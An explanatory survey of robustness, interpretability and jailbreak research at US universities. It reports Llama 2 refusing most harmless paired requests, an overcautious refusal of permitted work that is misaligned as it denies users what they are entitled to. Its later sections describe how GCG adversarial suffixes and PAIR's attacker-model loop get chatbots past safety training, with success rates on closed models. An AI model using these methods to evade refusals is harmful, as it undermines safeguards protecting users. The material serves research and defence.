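# AI safety, interpretability and robustness research at US universities beyond Stanford, MIT and NYU

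## The university groups and the problems they work on

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how people can prevent it. Much of it grew out of older research. Robustness researchers study whether a model still gives right answers when someone tampers with its input, and interpretability researchers try to explain what a model computes to reach an answer. Before about 2023, most academics in these fields called their work, along with research on privacy and fairness, trustworthy machine learning. Stanford, MIT and New York University have well-known programmes, but many of the methods that researchers and companies now use to attack, defend, inspect and test AI models came from other US universities.

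The university groups are academic labs, usually made up of one or a few professors with their doctoral students and postdocs. Most of their leaders came from computer security, machine learning theory, computer vision or data visualization rather than from work called AI safety, and they applied methods first built for image classifiers and ordinary software to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A Maryland project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a typical mix of backgrounds. Maryland Today described a team with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer vision working on defences against inputs designed to fool a model.

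### How the models work

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. A spam filter small enough to work out by hand has all the parts. Suppose it takes two inputs, the number of links in a message (x₁) and the number of earlier messages from the same sender (x₂), and computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

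score = h₁ − 3h₂ − 4

A score above zero means spam. A message with three links, from someone who has written once before, gives h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 and a score of 1, so it goes to the spam folder.

The fixed numbers in the formulas, such as the 2 and the −3, are the weights. The intermediate results, here 5 and 0, are the activations, which change with each message. Without the "max(0, …)" step, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and stacking more layers would add nothing. Large networks work the same way, with billions of weights.

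A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number in the calculation changes slightly. For example, the number of links is multiplied by a weight of 2, so with three links, lowering that weight to 1.9 lowers the score by 0.3. In training, a program measures the error on an example, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the inputs to find changes that fool the network. The gradient for the number of links is 2, so deleting one link lowers the score from 1 to −1 and the message gets through. The shortened message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation.

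Researchers can also change values inside the calculation. Overwriting h₁ with zero drops the score to −4, which shows that all the evidence for spam came through h₁. They call such a change an intervention, and much interpretability research consists of intervening in much larger models. Changing weights can have lasting effects. In *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, David Bau describes a small edit to the language model GPT-J that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences quite unlike the one his group had used for the edit.

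A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares it to Google's autocomplete, with books, articles and web pages as training data in place of past searches. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

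pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. The part of this training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. In an example from Wagner (2024), *Security for Large Language Models*, a user asks for a racist joke and the model replies that it can't help with that. Safety training has shifted the model's weights so that, after such a request, tokens that begin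 a refusal score higher than tokens that begin a joke, but it leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what safety training taught it to refuse. At Illinois, Haohan Wang and his doctoral student Haibo Jin build jailbreaks to find weak points and strengthen the safeguards (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2025).

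What an outsider can do to a model depends heavily on their access to it. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access gives them the weights, so they can compute every activation and gradient. In the spam example, a white-box attacker can calculate the two input gradients directly from the formulas. A black-box attacker who sees the score has to estimate them by sending altered copies of the message and comparing the scores, which takes one extra query per input. That means two extra queries for the spam filter, but 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition research. Each query gives the attacker even less information if the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam".

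Most commercial chatbots offer only black-box access, while open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow both kinds of work. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the Harvard computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in 2023, in Portuguese, what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. The reply suggested that the model might hold an internal estimate of her gender. Her lab then looked for such estimates in Meta's open LLaMA model and built TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays the model's current estimates of a user's age, gender and income and lets the user change them.

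### Who works where

| University | Lead faculty | Original field | Main line of work | Well-known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | Machine learning | Guaranteed robustness, language model security | The 2023 automated jailbreak attack on chatbots |
| Princeton | Peter Henderson, Prateek Mittal | Law and machine learning; computer security | Fragility of safety training, AI policy | The 2023 finding that a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) weakens refusals |
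| Harvard | Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg | Data visualization | Interpretability for ordinary users | TalkTuner |
| Northeastern | David Bau | Computer vision | Finding and editing what a model has stored | ROME, the 2022 method behind the Eiffel Tower edit |
| Illinois | Bo Li, Haohan Wang, Varun Chandrasekaran | Machine learning, security and privacy | Trustworthiness tests, jailbreaks | DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite |
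| Maryland | Tom Goldstein, Furong Huang | Signal processing, applied mathematics, machine learning | Robustness, watermarks | The 2023 watermark for machine-written text |
| Penn | Hamed Hassani, George Pappas, Eric Wong | Electrical and systems engineering, machine learning | Jailbreak attacks and defences, safety of robots | JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark |
| Berkeley, outside the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Dawn Song, David Wagner, Jacob Steinhardt | Computer security, statistics | Security of agents (models that act through tools), robustness | SecAlign, a defence against instructions hidden in data |
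| Michigan | Atul Prakash (for the 2018 work) | Computer security | Attacks on physical systems | Stickers that made a classifier misread stop signs, 2018 |
| Washington | Tadayoshi Kohno (for the 2018 work) | Computer security | Attacks on physical systems | The same stop-sign attack, a joint project |
| Chicago | Ben Zhao, Heather Zheng (for the 2023 work) | Computer security, networking | Tools that protect people from AI models | Glaze, which shields artists' styles from imitation, 2023 |

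Several of these universities have more than one group. Carnegie Mellon also has a centre for theoretical work. CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* warns that focusing only on today's systems could hide problems that future ones will bring.

Researchers move between these universities, and sometimes back. Bo Li was an Illinois professor in June 2023, when Seidlitz (2023) profiled her work in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*. When DecodingTrust won an award that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, UChicago Computer Science presented it as the work of a Chicago professor. In 2026 she was back on the Illinois faculty as an associate professor, according to the University of Illinois directory entry *Bo Li* and the profile *Bo Li* on the site of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder.

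Students and postdocs carry methods between universities. Bau took his doctorate at MIT after more than a decade as an engineer at Google, spent a year in Wattenberg's Harvard lab, and started at Northeastern in 2022. Alexander Robey did his doctorate at Penn under Hassani and Pappas, then a postdoc with Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, according to his CV. His publications, listed in ML Anthology's *Robey, Alexander*, include a jailbreak defence with his Penn advisers and a later paper with Kolter, from 2025, on building safety into a model's initial training. Micah Goldblum earned both his degrees at Maryland, then went to New York University and on to Columbia, and he still writes papers with Maryland's Goldstein, according to his CV at Columbia Engineering (2025).

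Professors who take jobs at companies mostly keep their university posts. Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter* also lists him as an OpenAI board member who chairs its safety and security committee and as a co-founder of the security company Gray Swan AI. In remarks published by Fortune (2025), he said AI safety includes cyberattacks and bioweapons as well as chatbots' effects on mental health. Wattenberg works part-time at Google DeepMind, and Viégas also has a post at Google, according to IAPP's *Fernanda Viégas*. Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor and chief executive of Transluce, a research organization he co-founded, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Students also spend time at companies. Luxi He, a Princeton doctoral student, has been a student researcher at Google and took up a summer fellowship at Anthropic.

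Somesh Jha at Wisconsin brought ideas from software security to adversarial examples, and David Evans at the University of Virginia helped build an early detector for adversarial images. Doctoral research at Penn State covers prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in data that a model reads, and Neil Gong at Duke has worked on measuring it. Ohio State researchers built Mind2Web, a dataset for agents that browse the web. Earlence Fernandes at UC San Diego studies attacks on agents, and Yue Zhao runs a lab at USC whose auditing tool flagged 13,947 vulnerabilities across 18,899 add-ons for AI agents. Vitaly Shmatikov at Cornell co-developed a 2017 attack that reveals whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shengwei An at Virginia Tech describes work on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

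### What an academic lab can and cannot do

The clearest difference is computing power. Zhao offers his collaborators the lab's own graphics processors, credits for querying commercial models, and cloud time mainly from Amazon and the National Science Foundation. That is enough to test finished models or fine-tune small ones, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* announced a $9 million federal grant to the university for a shared service that lets researchers study the internals of models too big for their own machines. The service depends on open weights, however, and grants of this kind don't give academics access to the internals of closed models or to their training data.

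Company researchers have a model's weights, training records and unreleased versions, while outside researchers get only the access the company allows. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which Bau co-wrote, concludes that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. Companies have since made some concessions. OpenAI changed its terms to protect academic safety research after reading a draft policy proposal, according to press coverage that Robey collects on his website. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November admits staff from four safety and research organizations, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers were disappointed with it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety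 group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Academics have an advantage in publishing because they can report weaknesses in several companies' products at once without anyone's permission. Li and her co-authors reported that misleading instructions fooled GPT-4 more easily than the older GPT-3.5, and they put up a public leaderboard for comparing models. Academics' independence has limits, since much of the money comes from the industry under study. In his 2024 slides, Wagner thanks Google and OpenAI among the funders of Berkeley's security work, and his student Sizhe Chen lists support from programmes tied to Google and Meta. Zhao, who publishes a dated statement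 that no company employs him, announced an Amazon research award in March 2026. None of this shows that a funder has influenced a result.

A company post can also give an academic influence while making them somewhat less open. Kolter's committee has the final say over releases of new OpenAI models, according to the Chinese outlet CNMO科技 in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The outlet also noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on a series of security incidents at the company.

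A doctoral student who builds a thesis around one model will probably defend it several model generations later. Robey's doctorate ran from August 2018 to August 2024, and ChatGPT came out in his fifth year. Journal publication adds to the delay. SmoothLLM, Robey's jailbreak defence, reached its journal in 2025, after he had graduated. Companies, by contrast, can reassign a team in a week. But six years also give a student time to learn a subject properly before anyone knows what it will be good for. Bau's thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, came out of a computer vision lab in 2021, and a year later he and his co-authors were editing facts inside GPT.

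## Proving that a classifier cannot be fooled

A defender has to rule out every input that could fool a classifier, because an attacker needs only one. For years researchers published defences for image classifiers after testing them against the attacks they knew about, and others then broke them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), both then at Berkeley, got past ten published methods of detecting adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. All nine were supposed to hold even when the attacker had full access to the model, but six failed completely and a seventh failed in part.

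Those seven defences all disrupted the gradient that an attacker with white-box access follows to find adversarial examples, but they did not remove the adversarial examples. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, such as a filter that cleans up the image. Others altered the image at random, so that each gradient calculation gave a different direction, or ran it through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large to use.

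A cleaning filter returns almost the same image it receives. To get around it, the attackers ran it normally to get the model's answer but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against the random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, an ordinary network gets about 95% right. Under attack, four of the defences, each used on its own, scored between 0% and 9%.

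Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, held up better. A network trained this way still got 47% of CIFAR-10 images right when the attacker could shift every colour value by about eight grey levels out of 255. But that figure reflects only the attacks that were tried, and a better attack could lower it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that, over a decade, most new defences without proofs turned out to be flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

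Certified robustness means a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, including one from a future attack, can change the model's answer on a given input. Researchers have mostly tried to get such proofs by calculating limits on what a network can output, or by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the model's most common answer.

### Bounding every possible output

The small spam filter from the previous section shows how the calculation works. It gave a score of 1 to a message with three links and one earlier message from the sender, and it classifies anything above zero as spam. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. (A message can't contain a quarter of a link, but the brightness of a pixel can change by small fractions.) The number of links is then between 2.75 and 3.25, and the number of earlier messages is between 0.75 and 1.25. Applying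 the formulas to those ranges puts h₁ between 4.25 and 5.75, keeps h₂ at 0, and puts the score between 0.25 and 1.75. Because the score always stays above zero, we know without testing any attacks that none of that size can work.

In larger networks the ranges become too wide to be useful. Suppose two activations both equal an input x between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the two ranges will compute a range of −1 to 1 for it. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer. A method of this type never certifies anything false, but it often fails to certify a network that is in fact safe.

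Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, then both at Carnegie Mellon, published an influential way to tighten the limits in 2018. They replaced each "max(0, …)" step with a slightly larger region with straight edges, which turns finding the worst case into an optimization problem that computers handle well. They also used the resulting bound during training so that the network would be easy to certify. But this training weakened the networks and pushed many of their weights to zero.

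A related method from the same year, CROWN, tracks straight-line limits in terms of the original input instead of bare ranges. In the example with two equal activations, the lines cancel and the program finds the correct answer, zero. Its successor, alpha-beta-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the limits as tight as possible (the "alpha" part) and splits cases that remain undecided (the "beta" part). To split a case, it takes an activation that might or might not be zero and bounds the output again under each possibility. With enough time, splitting settles many cases that a single pass cannot, but each split can double the work.

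A team from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA won the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for such programs (VNN-COMP award, 2021). Huan Zhang, the first team member named on the award, was then at Carnegie Mellon and now leads the work at Illinois. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists an all-Illinois team that again finished first.

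### Voting over noisy copies

In 2019 no bounding method worked on a network big enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem by using only the network's outputs. Its method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. Other researchers had already proposed this method and proved weaker guarantees for it. The Carnegie Mellon group proved the strongest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone.

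Let σ be the amount of noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of a perturbation is its ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

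This works because moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. With two classes, the worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. A move of length d then lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

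Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the winner takes 90% of the vote against 10% for the runner-up. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of that size confined to one colour value shifts it by 163 of the 255 grey levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it shifts each by only 0.42 of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store. Changing every value by one full level, which nobody would notice, has a size of about 1.5 and falls outside the guarantee. The proof is sound for the region it covers, but that region is tiny. At this resolution, the eight-level attacks on every value that broke the 2018 defences would be about 19 times too large for it.

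On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured how often the classifier was both right and provably stable:

| Certified radius | Right and certified | Right on untouched images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but lowers ordinary accuracy, because noisier pictures are harder to recognise. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the method estimates them from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, it can't certify a radius much beyond four times σ. Classifying an image without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but at that number the system declined to answer for 12% of images. The jailbreak defence SmoothLLM later applied the same idea of voting over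 altered copies to prompts.

### Patches

A limit on the total change to a picture doesn't describe some attacks well. Someone who puts a sticker on an object can change a small part of the picture by any amount while leaving the rest unchanged. Two groups of researchers at Maryland built certificates for this case.

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used ranges like those in the spam example. For each place where the patch could go, the method lets the covered pixels take any value, keeps the others fixed, and checks that the classifier's answer stays the same. A certificate for a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image has to cover all 784 possible positions. The ranges grow so fast that the network needs special training to limit them, and this training greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

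In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2020) hid most of the image instead of adding noise. Their classifier guesses a label from each narrow vertical strip of the image, and the label with the most votes wins. If the strips are four pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of them, wherever it is placed. At worst, it moves eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 16, so a lead of more than 16 out of 32 votes is safe. The method uses no random sampling, so the certificate is certain rather than 99.9% likely. It lost much less ordinary accuracy than Chiang's method, but still lost some because a strip four pixels wide often shows too little of an object to identify it.

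### Whether anyone attacks this way

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that research on small perturbations had drifted away from security. Papers usually cited attackers as their motivation, but Gilmer's group found few realistic situations in which an attacker must start from one particular image and change it invisibly. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose a different one, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The simplest attack is to keep submitting ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. The smoothed ImageNet classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 misclassifies a third of unaltered images.

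Schwinn and colleagues answer part of this criticism by pointing out that limits on the attacker make measurement possible, since an attacker with no limits can swap the image for another one and beat any defence. A small-perturbation test is then a minimum requirement, because a model that fails on changes nobody can see is unlikely to do better against a less restricted attacker. This justifies the limit as a research tool, but it does not show that a certificate at radius 0.5 protects a deployed product, so Gilmer's objection still stands on that point.

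This objection applies less to bounding methods, because they can check regions that have nothing to do with attackers. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers want to know whether the advice is right across a range of speeds and positions. The contest's standard set has 186 such questions, and early programs needed from seconds to days for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186 with less than two minutes allowed for each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can now run alpha-beta-CROWN on these networks from inside MATLAB. Other tasks in the contest cover power grids, aircraft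 maintenance and the stability of drones.

### How far verification has got

The Illinois program won again in 2026, with 2,344 points in the main track. A new entrant, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279 points and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The contest also included two vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models but have only about 70,000 parameters each. The Illinois program solved 123 of 200 questions about them, a set chosen to leave out the easy ones. An Australian entry, ACT,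 reported proofs for all 200. The organisers can only catch a false proof when some program finds a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed the images for which a standard attack finds one. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score should be treated with some caution.

Accuracy remains the larger problem. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to certify, Ladner and colleagues list these results, with the attacker free to change every colour value by up to the stated amount:

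| Allowed change per value | Right on untouched images | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 84–85% | 60–66% |
| 8 grey levels | 57–58% | 35% |

The 2018 attacks used changes of eight levels. After eight years of work, researchers can guarantee resistance to changes of that size for about a third of small images, using networks that misclassify more than 40% of images even with no attacker present. Checking is also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of 60,000 checks on these and similar networks ran out of time, and for one network 14% did.

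The proofs also have a gap, because most of them treat arithmetic as exact while computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in 2025 that fooled a network on one machine and not on another. The organisers responded in 2026 with stricter rules for counterexamples, but they acknowledge that results can still vary for cases very close to the boundary. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses rounding directly, but its largest test case has 170,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as VGG16.

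Researchers mostly cannot produce such proofs for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and checks whether small numerical changes to its representation of a text can alter the next token. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety margin of 1.5, but sampling and attacks showed that some certificates were wrong. Raising the margin to 2 removed the errors found and reduced the certified share to 40%. Because the margin is based on tests, the result is not a strict proof.

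Even a perfect proof of that kind would leave the hard part of the problem unsolved. Two images are close if their colour values are close, but there is no agreed measure of closeness for sentences, and a person attacking a chatbot can type anything. Kolter had worked on both kinds of certificate, and by 2023 was giving talks on attacks against ChatGPT and Bard, according to the abstract of his *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*.

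## Automated jailbreak attacks on language models

Kolter's talks concerned a type of attack that he and five co-authors from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind released in July 2023. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, trying one pretext after another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a program that automates this work by searching for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it.

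Programs that fool image classifiers had existed for about ten years, but they had not worked well on text. An attacker can change an image in small steps that follow the gradient, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. A Llama model has about 32,000 tokens to choose from, so even a ten-token sequence has about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations. The search would be easy if attackers could give a chatbot raw numbers instead of words, but those numbers usually don't correspond to any text a person can type.

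Zou and colleagues suspect that habit played a part too. Earlier researchers mostly attacked programs that classify text, such as those that sort reviews into good and bad. Those attacks had to preserve the text's meaning, because a review turned into gibberish has no correct label. A chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever text follows it, so it has failed if added gibberish makes it comply.

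### How the search works

The program needs a number to improve. It uses the probability that the model will open its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, written as a loss that falls as the probability rises:

L = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three tokens of an opening, the whole opening has a probability of 0.004 and the loss is 5.5. A change to the suffix that raises the first probability to 0.1 cuts the loss to 3.2.

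The attack assumes that a model that has begun to agree will carry on. Targeting a complete harmful answer would tie the search to one of many possible wordings. Targeting a single agreeable token would constrain the search too little, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce an agreeable start.

To lower the loss, the program first computes the gradient as if tokens could blend into one another, which gives a shortlist of promising replacements for each position in the suffix. The shortlist is only a rough guess, because the gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a whole token is a large one. The program therefore tests a random sample of the swaps on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process. The team called this method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

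To find one suffix that works on many requests and several models, the program adds up the losses across them and keeps a swap only if it lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current ones.

### Open models, then closed ones

The team built a test set, AdvBench, with 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. They reported the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the forbidden behaviour. For the instructions, success meant a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes had to decide. Their automatic check looked only for stock refusal phrases.

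"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes attacks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2 chat model. A suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that differs mainly in choosing in advance which token position to change at each step, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. In a separate test of making the models output exact harmful strings, the new method succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

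The result that drew attention came almost by accident. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the team was discussing its findings, and to their surprise it worked. The team then took suffixes built on open models and sent them, with 388 harmful requests, to models whose weights they had never seen:

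| Closed model | Developer | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries, and for PaLM 2 the team also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. Even so, the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 is too large to be due to scoring alone.

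Zou and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similarities between the models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and image-model researchers already knew that attacks transfer easily from a copied model to the original. Models trained on similar text may also learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain why the suffixes worked at all on Google's and Anthropic's models.

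Later work found transfer less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Models whose safety training used people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to break, even with a suffix built directly on them. Models trained only on example conversations broke easily. These included Vicuna, which the 2023 team had used to build its suffixes. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of transfer is how far a suffix pushes a model's activations away from a pattern linked to refusal.

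Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They released the method and the code but kept complete suffixes out of the paper. They argued that the technique was simple enough for any determined group to find, and that hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. They expected their examples to stop working, but not the underlying problem to go away. "We simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening," said Matt Fredrikson, one of the Carnegie Mellon professors. He worried less about rude chatbots than about attackers hijacking systems that act without human supervision.

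### One model attacking another

The gradient attack needs a model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each request, and filters can easily detect the gibberish it produces. Chao, Robey and colleagues at Penn introduced an attack called PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). PAIR only needs to send the model prompts and read its replies, and it uses at most 90 queries.

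In PAIR, an attacker model receives a forbidden goal and writes a prompt in plain language, using con artists' techniques such as role-play and appeals to authority. The target model replies, and a judge program scores the reply to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker model gets the prompt, the reply and the score, writes down what to improve, and tries again. PAIR runs many of these conversations in parallel.

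Against Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of ten queries for each success, which took about half a minute and cost around three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on a specialized processor. Across 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Google's Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's gradient-based suffixes. Most successes came in the first or second round, so PAIR seems to succeed largely by trying many different stories rather than refining one.

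### A common test

By 2024, jailbreak papers were hard to compare because they used different requests, calculated costs differently and often withheld their prompts. Much of the Penn team joined researchers in Switzerland to build a shared test. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours, in ten categories, with a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about companies that have misused donations. The harmless requests test whether a model refuses too much. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them even without an attack, which partly explains its good record against jailbreaks.

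The project also keeps a public archive of the prompts, replies and verdicts for each attack, which is more than the Carnegie Mellon team had been willing to release. The organizers reasoned that the attack code was already public and that developers could train models on the archive. They showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

To choose a judge, they had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and replies, added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and tested six automatic judges on all 300. A judge that searched for refusal phrases was right 56% of the time, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4 and 90.7% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. They picked Llama 3 because its weights are open and won't change without notice, and they barred entrants from using it while building their attacks.

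JailbreakBench's scores reversed the ranking in the PAIR paper, where PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna and GCG on 56%. With the same 100 requests and the same version of Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 80% and PAIR on 69% in JailbreakBench. The most obvious difference is the judge. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard, a filter model that missed 61% of the genuine jailbreaks in JailbreakBench's comparison. PAIR can also keep trying until its judge accepts a response, so its successes tend to include the judge's false positives, while GCG submits one finished prompt.

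### What counts as success

A small invented case shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose someone asks a model four times for a phishing email:

| Reply | Judge that looks for refusal phrases | Judge that reads the content |
|---|---|---|
| Says it can't help | Failure | Failure |
| Restates the request in other words | Success | Failure |
| Explains how to recognise phishing | Success | Failure |
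| Writes a usable email | Success | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | **75%** | **25%** |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found larger gaps in practice. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the replies in three ways. Four of the attacks, averaged over the models, came out like this:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model scoring against written criteria |
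|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a rare language | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62% | 7% | 53% |

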